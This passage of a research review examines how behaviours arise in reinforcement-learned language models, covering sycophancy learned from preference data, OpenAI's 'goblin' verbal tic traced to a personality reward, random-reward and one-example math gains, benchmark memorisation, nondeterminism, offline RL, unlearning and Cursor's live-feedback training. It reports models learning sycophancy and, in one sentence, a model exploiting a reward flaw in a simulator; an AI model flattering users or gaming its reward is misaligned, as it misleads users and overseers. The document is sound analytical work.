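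A random 75,000 pairs from that half reproduced the full effect. This alone doesn't prove that the cause is diffuse, since a random sample would also include its share of any concentrated set of bad examples. Stronger evidence comes from a second method, which chose the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most. Under OLMo's own training settings, these had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. The failed probe filter is slightly weaker evidence, because Blank and colleagues' formula takes one set of activations from the model after DPO, whereas Xiao and Aranguri had found it better to take both from the model before DPO.

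Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar result for supervised fine-tuning. They tried to remove habits such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. Whichever method ranked the examples, removing the top 10% was generally no better than removing a random 10%, with refusal of harmful requests the main exception. Even deleting the bold markers from the training data did not make the model use bold type less often. A language-model judge could, however, find a concentrated cause when there was one. In a mixture of 6,000 harmful financial examples and 6,000 ordinary ones, it found 97% of the harmful examples, and removing the examples it picked eliminated the resulting misbehaviour.

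Ranking individual examples is of little use when thousands of them each contribute a little. The developer can still look for a cause in the models that produced the examples. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 study, the largest reduction, 85%, came from removing all the data from four source models. GRPO has no teachers to replace, because the model writes its own answers. If many of those answers each contribute slightly to an unwanted habit, the developer has to examine the reward and the model that training started from.

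## Does a behaviour come from the rollouts, the reward or the earlier model?

When a language model shows an unwanted behaviour after reinforcement learning, its developer can check three possible causes, each of which needs a different fix. The model may have learned the behaviour from a few unusual rollouts, the reward may have reinforced it throughout training, or the model may have had it before reinforcement learning began.

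| Cause | Where to look | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Particular rollouts | Unusual or wrongly scored answers in the log | Remove or rescore them, then retrain |
| The reward | Scores for answers to the same task, with and without the habit | The reward |
| The earlier model | How common the habit was before this stage of training | Earlier training data, or the choice of starting model |

Developers who misidentify the source of a behaviour waste work on the wrong fix. If the reward reinforces the behaviour, deleting the rollouts that show it won't help for long, because the model will generate more of them and receive the same reward. If the behaviour came from the earlier model, it may remain in the next version even after developers correct the reward.

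The causes can also combine, since a reward can only reinforce answers that the model writes. To separate their effects, an investigator has to change one and hold the other two fixed.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

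Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where most of them came from. Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

This suggested that the Nerdy personality was involved, but it didn't yet show that the reward was. The instructions for that personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might produce some mentions of goblins without any training.

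OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The comparison was informative because it held the task fixed. If OpenAI had pooled outputs from all tasks, creature words might have correlated with high scores only because they appeared more often in easier tasks. The comparison also needed only text and scores, so it avoided the gradient-size confound that spoiled the attribution tests.

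### What OpenAI had to infer

Outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, not because the reward responded to the words themselves. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again. OpenAI reports no such test and does not give the size of the score differences.

The personality reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without them might triple from 0.05% to 0.15%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy answers to the ordinary ones. This is plausible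 because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, but another change in training could also have raised both rates.

Retraining the model without the personality reward would have tested the whole explanation, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account because it includes neither the reward nor the rollouts. The reward is still the best-supported cause, since OpenAI has direct evidence that it gave higher scores to answers with the habit.

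### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

One likely route was the reuse of model outputs. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

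A habit that began with a reward can therefore reach a later model through ordinary training data. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's rewards could miss the habit's source, unless the developers had recorded which model wrote each example. OpenAI does not estimate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused answers and how much from any further training on the old reward.

Employees noticed the goblins in Codex immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction there telling GPT-5.5 to avoid them. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The instruction suppresses the behaviour but doesn't change the parameters that produce it.

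### Higher scores from random rewards

OpenAI's evidence suggests that the behaviour came from a reward. But in 2025, several experiments seemed to show that the reward hardly mattered, at least for mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and varied the rule that decided which answers earned a reward of 1 rather than 0. They used the same training questions for every rule except the one that rewarded wrong answers, which used only the questions where the model's most common answer was wrong.

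Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, its score had risen as follows.

| An answer earns 1 if it... | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
| matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches a wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

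When a coin toss decides the rewards, GRPO still compares each answer's reward with the group average, so it penalises the answers that lose the toss. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. The number of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the model could already do. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

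The change in style can explain roughly half of the gain. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 95.6% code would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems.

They also changed the use of code directly. When they made every answer begin with a sentence about using Python, Qwen's score rose by 15 points without any training, while the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6 points. Rewarding Qwen for putting its answer in a box stopped helping when answers that used Python could no longer earn the reward. But rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the only explanation.

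### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reward for correct answers but removed nearly all the problems. They filled each batch with 128 copies of a single problem and had the model write eight answers to each copy. With the best single problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

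One of the most effective problems asked for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do nearly all of it, and it gave the right answer, 12.7, in more than half of 128 attempts. The official answer was 12.8, so the dataset's only label was slightly wrong.

Wang and colleagues then changed that label. These are the best MATH-500 scores from each run.

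| Label for the sail problem | Score |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| A huge number the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guessed it) | 57.0% |

When the label was a huge number, the model never earned a reward. Its gain probably came from the part of the training objective that encourages varied output. Training on that part alone raised the score to 63.4% within 20 steps. The label 4 gave worse results because the model could learn to give that answer.

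Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model put a final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and about 40% of its answers ended in repetition. Rewarding it only for using the box raised its score by 29.0 points to 65.0%, compared with a gain of 37.6 points from training with correct answers on the full dataset. Training with correct answers therefore seems to have taught the model something more, or at least brought out more of what it knew.

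Prompting produced similar gains without changing any parameters. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on that problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post accompanying the random-reward study, reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt, only slightly less than the gain from the coin-toss training.

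These results are good evidence that the starting model could already solve many of the problems it was failing. Its low starting scores are therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much it learned from training.

### How a coin toss can change a model

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, stops a purely random signal from cancelling out on average, as it otherwise should.

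Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that since the model wrote the rollout, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage can change it. Random rewards produce positive and negative advantages equally often, so the updates cancel while the probability is within the limits and push it back when it goes outside them.

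For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping can push the probability up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only push its probability up. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it in three ways. None of these runs repeated the improvement within 650 steps, and further runs with other random seeds got better or worse by chance. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, they present clipping as the mechanism behind the improvement and warn that large gains on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

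Others disagree about how much clipping matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a study that found the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

### Memorised test questions

The starting model may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly.

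Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems, each requiring five or ten calculations, that could not have been in any earlier dataset. They trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on 300. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers.

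The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence about what caused the gains. It used long calculations with awkward decimals, and its correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. Random rewards might fail on this test because writing Python without running it doesn't help much with such calculations, rather than because the problems are new. A fairer test would use new competition problems similar to those in MATH-500.

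The questions in the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, were written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on these questions, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the memorisation account, although harder questions would also leave less room for gains from code or tidier answers.

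The clipping and memorisation explanations could both be right. If clipping strengthens whatever the model is already likely to write, it will strengthen memorised answers too. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how those answers reappear. The code may also have been memorised, since some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems included working Python.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* defends its random-reward results by noting that its training questions do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. That is little evidence about whether the test questions leaked, which is what would inflate a score.

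### Other starting models

If the earlier model determines what random rewards do, other models should respond differently. Shao and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped Llama or OLMo 2 and sometimes made them worse. Training on one problem also helped other models less. Wang and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% by training it on the sail problem, compared with 43.2% when they used the full dataset.

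The effect is not unique to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards also helped Llama on two reasoning tasks, where it almost never wrote code. The match between a model and a task may matter more than the model family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the starting model more directly. It trained two saved versions of OLMo 2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed much more than the other. The difference must therefore have come from the state of the model. In another test, the training prompts were strings of random tokens, and adding a request to solve a maths problem changed the result sharply. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

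### Rechecking the wrong answers

The random-reward results could encourage developers to stop paying for accurate labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 answers from the *Spurious Rewards* dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

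They cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. A program compared the "wrong" label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed.
4. The researchers checked samples by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until they found no errors in a sample of 100.

This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems, some of which may still have correct labels. If only 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time.

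Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned wrong answers than when trained on correct answers. In the original study, the difference was 5 points. The model trained on the cleaned wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for using the answer box. When models had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

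The incorrect labels did harm partly because they came from the starting model's mistakes. The model's average reward was 149% higher on them than on correct labels, and its answers became less varied. In effect, the reward reinforced errors the model already tended to make. The reward and the earlier model together caused the problem, and removing a few rollouts would not have fixed it.

Ordinary human errors in training data also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

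Wrong labels are less harmful when the model rarely gives the same wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues randomly altered 60% of their labels, the MATH-500 score fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. At 90%, which left about 120 problems correctly labelled, it fell to 67.8%, still slightly above the result for the answer box alone. Zhu and Kang found that the model ended up worse than it had started when every label was a random number and none was correct.

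They did not test random rewards, which a coin toss assigns to right and wrong answers alike. Training on a wrong label instead rewards the same mistake every time. Their study therefore undermines the claim that training works nearly as well with wrong labels, but it does not refute the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

### What now stands

Random rewards can raise a model's score on a familiar benchmark by bringing out what it had already learned. *Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether the cause is clipping, contamination or the strength of the starting model, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The case that correct rewards add something is stronger, because they did better on new AIME questions and new arithmetic, and replacing them with wrong labels did measurable harm.

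If a habit becomes more common during training, that alone doesn't show that the reward caused it. An investigator should first measure how common the habit was in the starting model, then repeat a short stretch of training with random rewards. If the habit grows just as fast as it did with the original reward, the reward's content probably isn't the cause. Training a different starting model with the original reward would show whether the habit depends on what the first model had already learned.

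OpenAI's comparison directly measures which answers received higher rewards, which the mathematics studies mostly do not. But OpenAI does not say how often the model mentioned goblins before the personality training, or whether random rewards would also have made such mentions more common. It removed the reward and filtered the data in the same round of repairs. That was sensible if both the reward and the data had contributed, but if the next model stops mentioning goblins, nobody will be able to tell which repair was responsible.

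## Is a complete record enough to repeat, replace or undo learning?

To find out which of its two repairs stopped the goblins, OpenAI could train the same model twice, with a different repair each time. The comparison would be useful only if two runs with the same settings normally gave similar results. In the QZXBT test, changing only the random seed changed the results a great deal.

Even with complete records, a developer needs more than the saved data to rerun the training exactly, train a new system on that data without letting it act, or undo the effect of an experience that should never have been included.

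### Repeating a run

To rerun the training exactly, the developer needs the starting parameters, software versions, random seeds and order of the updates. She also needs computers that do the arithmetic the same way every time.

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then rounds 1000 + 8 to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each word.

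Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

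The answers differed because the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Each answer therefore depended slightly on how busy the server was. With code that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In supervised learning, a rounding difference changes the parameters slightly but leaves the data the same. In reinforcement learning, it can also change a word in a rollout, and then the reward, the next update and all later rollouts. The developer can avoid this by training on the saved rollouts instead of generating new ones. She still needs repeatable gradients, and one common step in calculating them is slower when the additions must follow a fixed order. Saved rollouts also can't show the effect of a different reward, because a model trained with that reward would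 have written different answers.

Exact repetition now adds less computing time. The code from Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix only the few settings that depend on batch size. Their system took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes another source of variation, the number of processors that share a model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers working with the slime project have extended Thinking Machines Lab's method to make entire reinforcement learning runs reproducible.

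Training can be repeated exactly if the environment is a set of mathematics problems and the hardware and software stay the same, but not if the environment includes users.

### When on-policy data are off-policy

Developers of language models usually generate rollouts with one program, the sampler, and calculate updates with another, the trainer. Even with identical parameters, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used sampler, explains that samplers tend to do each sum in one go, while trainers split it across many processors. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because a tiny difference can change which parts receive the token.

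The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this. Training went smoothly when the researchers either weighted the data by the ratio of the two probabilities or made the two programs match exactly. Xin and colleagues likewise found that GRPO collapsed with the standard system but stayed stable with theirs.

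Stale parameters create a larger gap than rounding does. To save time, some systems let the sampler keep generating text with old parameters while the trainer updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of these updates from that of rounding. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50. The trainer gives it 0.48 with the same parameters and 0.60 after several updates. The overall ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, which is 0.96 from rounding times 1.25 from the updates. To separate the two, an investigator needs the old parameters as well as the sampler's probability, so that she can recompute the token's probability in the trainer.

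Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training in which the sampling and training programs matched. They then deliberately created each kind of mismatch, using one sampler that rounded more coarsely and another that kept the starting parameters throughout.

| Correction | Coarse rounding | Starting parameters |
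|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Weighting by the probability ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Weighting and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Even if every possible next word had the same advantage, a mismatched sampler would still push the model in some direction. Centring subtracts that push. This was enough for the rounding error, which stayed roughly constant, but the error from stale parameters grew because each biased update widened the mismatch, which then biased the next update.

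*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, rather than being a fixed rounding error. It reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps training stable. Runs of 40 steps are too short to rule out such growth. Both remedies could work, since making the programs match removes the initial error and smaller updates would keep it from growing.

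### The case for a frozen dataset

With offline reinforcement learning, the developer can collect, inspect, document and freeze the data before training starts. She can remove a dangerous rollout before a policy learns from it. If she later regrets including another, she can retrain without it, knowing that leaving it out from the start would not have changed the rest of the data.

Sometimes the only acceptable way to train a system is on existing records. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants a system to recommend treatments. The hospital can't let a half-trained system experiment on patients, but it can use records of past treatment.

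A dataset may not stay frozen. Bista warns that companies append new logs over weeks or months, so the users, the policy and the typical failures behind the data may change. Inspecting the data can also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. The preference data for OLMo 3 contained almost no visible examples of sycophancy, but the model still learned sycophancy from that data.

### Overvaluing untried actions

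A more basic difficulty is that the system has to estimate the value of actions that aren't in the recorded data. Suppose a robot in a doorway has five possible actions, each with a true value of 5. The dataset includes only walking forward, so the network has to estimate the other four values without data.

| Action | In the data? | Estimated value | Estimate minus a penalty of 4 for missing data |
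|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Left | No | 2 | −2 |
| Right | No | 4 | 0 |
| Back | No | 6 | 2 |
| Jump | No | 8 | 4 |

The four guesses are right on average, at 5. But the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so the robot jumps, based on an estimate of 8. Q-learning also uses that 8 to value the step that brought the robot to the doorway, so the error spreads to an action with plenty of data. A robot learning online would jump, receive 5 and lower its estimate, but an offline learner gets no new data to correct the error.

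Pessimistic methods lower the estimates for actions with little or no data, as in the last column, so the robot walks forward. This makes the system safer by keeping it close to what earlier policies did, but the robot would not jump even if jumping really were worth 8. Other methods directly limit how far the policy can depart from the recorded actions.

### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested whether data good enough for one learner are good enough for another. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled their movements learned to see properly.

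In the computer version, two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters learned to play Atari games. The active agent chose every action. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it.

The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew during training.

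In the forked version, the researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. They stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy started as a good player, with the same policy that generated its data, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the set-up at a time:

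- Networks of this kind learn partly from their own estimates, which can amplify mistakes. When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates as its targets instead, the gap shrank only slightly.
- When the active agent took more random actions, which gave the data better coverage, the passive agent came closer to its performance.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it had not simply trained too little.
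- When the passive agent shared all the active network's layers except the last, and trained only that one, it played equally well.

In another forked test, the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. It learned to do this accurately, but a policy that used its predictions still failed. The predictions were wrong for actions the frozen agent rarely took, and too high for some of them. The main cause of the failure therefore seems to be the combination of having little data on some actions and using a network that generalises badly to them.

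The gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. This data included the results of the passive agent's own mistakes, which the active agent's record could not include.

The agents in the tandem experiments used no pessimism, and their replay buffer held only the latest million steps. A larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline, although earlier researchers had good results offline with all 200 million steps of a training run. The tandem results are a strong reason to use pessimistic methods, but they don't show that offline learning can't work.

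### Who wrote the answers, and when

A language model starts from a better position than an Atari agent because it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) argues that people's code is close to what such a model would write. If so, training on a fixed set of human programs would be effectively on-policy, at least for programs the model might have written.

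To test such claims, researchers have to separate who wrote the data from whether new data keep arriving during training, a distinction made in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). For example, a model can train offline on answers it wrote the week before.

Who wrote the training answers seems to matter. *CroCo* (2026) trained the model EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when the pairs contained its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often about zero, when another model had written them. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the data rather than to its quality.

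How recently the model generated its training data also matters. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model wrote eight answers to each question and trained on those that were correct and short. In one version, the model wrote new answers at every training step, while in another it wrote enough for 50 steps at a time. The paper concludes that on-policy data contributed more to the results than the choice of training objective.

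In the Countdown runs where the sampler kept its starting parameters, all the rollouts came from the untrained model and could have been collected in advance. With both weighting and centring, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 32.0%, about three-fifths of the gain from on-policy training, which uses fresh data from the current model. Without any correction, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The test used only 64 puzzles and a very small model, so the three-fifths figure may not hold elsewhere.

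A developer can also compromise by freezing the data for a while and then collecting more. On a somewhat larger model, Li and colleagues found that weighting stopped working at step 11, when the weights had become so uneven that the data were only as useful as a fresh sample less than half the size. Their method, DLC, updates the sampler to the current parameters whenever this happens, which prevented collapses. The developer could inspect each new batch before training on it, as she would with an offline dataset, although the model would still influence its contents.

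### Deleting an experience but not its consequences

Suppose the user who watched the first cooking video asks the company to delete her data. European privacy law gives her a right to erasure. The company can delete the record and reverse its effect on the parameters, but the forty later cooking videos stay in the log, and the app has learned from them too.

The company could restore a version of the app saved just before the video and let it learn again, which would be re-collection. This would remove the video's consequences, but also everything useful the app had learned since.

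Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a cheaper way to get an equivalent result. They require that the system end up with the same distribution of possible outcomes as if a made-up user had taken the deleted user's place from the start. Their method adds random noise to the running totals that the system learns from:

1. The system counts how often each action led to each result, and chooses its policy using only the noisy totals.
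2. When a user asks for deletion, the system corrects the true totals.
3. For each affected total, it checks whether the old noisy value could plausibly have come from the corrected one.
4. If every value passes, it keeps them all. If one fails, it changes that value and reruns the learning from a later episode.

Suppose a true total was 40, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 gave 47. Deletion lowers the true total to 39. A noisy value of 47 is 0.93 times as likely with a total of 39 as with 40, so the system keeps it with probability 0.93. If the system keeps every noisy value, the later policies stay the same, so the data they collected can stay too.

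More noise makes reruns rarer but slows learning. For a million episodes of ten steps each, the paper's formula gives a 6% chance of a rerun if the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,700. That much noise would hide the results of an action tried a few hundred times.

A rerun also requires later users' responses to a different policy, but a log contains only their responses to the policy in place at the time. A simulator can supply the missing responses, but a company would have to collect new ones from its users. The method also works only for systems that keep a separate count for each state and action, and its storage grows with the number of episodes.

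### Making an agent perform badly

Methods for undoing learning in neural networks are approximate. TrajDeleter, which Gong and colleagues designed for offline reinforcement learning, lowers the agent's value estimates on the unwanted trajectories and keeps them high on the rest, then trains the agent further to restore stable behaviour. It takes about 1.5% of the time of retraining from scratch. The agents forgot 94.8% of the targeted trajectories on average, as measured by the researchers' own auditing tool.

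Forgetting is hard to define. Gong and colleagues look for worse performance in the states that the deleted trajectory visited. They took this idea from Ye and colleagues' work on unlearning a whole environment, which counts as successful if the agent does badly in that environment. But suppose a thousand trajectories pass through the same doorway and the developer deletes one. A robot retrained on the other 999 would still get through the doorway, so a robot that stumbles there after unlearning does not behave like one that never trained on the deleted trajectory. An outsider could even infer from the stumble what the developer deleted.

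The auditing tool has a similar weakness. It compares the altered agent with copies that did learn from the trajectory, and counts low similarity as success. But an agent can differ from those copies without resembling one that never saw the trajectory. Gong and colleagues also compared their agents with retrained ones, and the average returns differed by only 0.9–2.2%. This is good evidence that the agents kept their general skill, but little evidence that they forgot the deleted trajectories.

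### Forgetting a sequence of actions

Shi and Wang (2026) try to remove particular action sequences from language-model agents in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*. In their example, an agent has learned from a poisoned trajectory, which includes running a microwave on the way to putting an alarm clock on a desk. The developer can't simply ban running a microwave, because doing so is often legitimate.

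The method, GiRPO, adds the unwanted trajectory to a GRPO group and gives it a lower reward than any of the agent's real attempts. If four real attempts each had a reward of 10 and the unwanted trajectory had 9.9, ordinary GRPO would give the real attempts an advantage of 0.5 each and the unwanted one −2. GiRPO calculates the average from the real attempts alone and limits the penalty, so the advantages are 0 and −0.1.

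On one type of simulated household task, the share of attempts that exactly repeated an unwanted trajectory fell from 33.9% to 1.4%, while the success rate fell only from 91.5% to 88.4%. However, an attempt stops being an exact match as soon as one action changes, so the agent could pick up a clock by another route and still run a microwave. A language model's rating of how similar the attempts were to the unwanted trajectories fell much less, from 83.0% to 60.5%. In a test with a mixture of household tasks, this score fell from 75.4% to 70.4%.

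Part of the remaining similarity may be harmless, because there is a limited number of sensible ways to clean an object and put it away. A model retrained without the trajectories would show how much similarity to expect, but the main comparisons are with other unlearning methods.

### Auditing whether data were used

Outsiders may want to check whether a company trained on their data. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit for people who can use a system but can't see its parameters or training data. The auditor uploads documents, asks questions about them and gives feedback that would teach the model a recognisable behaviour. If the behaviour later appears, the company probably uses such documents in reinforcement learning. The audit tests the company's general practice, so it can't show whether the model trained on one particular document.

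If the company releases the model's parameters, an auditor can compare the trained model with the one it started from. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses this comparison to test whether particular prompts were part of RLVR training. Prompts that the starting model already handled well leave only weak traces, as we should expect, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A negative result can therefore mean that the company never used a prompt or that the model learned little from it.

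Neither audit tests for the later data that an experience led to. An auditor could correctly find that an app retains no trace of the first cooking video, even though the app still recommends cooking because of the forty videos that followed.

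## Does live user feedback correct a system or distort it?

In the tandem experiments, the passive agent caught up with its partner once half its training data came from its own play, because those data showed the results of its own mistakes. A product with many users supplies such data every day. If the video app recommends something dull, people swipe it away, and the company can train on the swipes. But the app would also learn from the videos people watch and later regret watching.

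### The case for training on real use

Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model, Composer, on how customers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives three reasons for doing so.

One argument for training on live user feedback is that simulated users are inaccurate. Coding models usually train in simulated environments, and a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer's behavior. Real users are also harder to fool. In a simulator, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will object, and their objections can lead developers to the flaw.

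The remaining reason is that frequent updates keep the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Meta has some evidence for this from its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, active users engaged 10.6% more with the copy trained on recent prompts.

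### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's training cycle has five steps:

1. Customers work with the current version of Composer, and the software records their responses.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's parameters.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions, partly with its own benchmark, CursorBench.
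5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours. Cursor reports the following changes from A/B testing of Composer 1.5.

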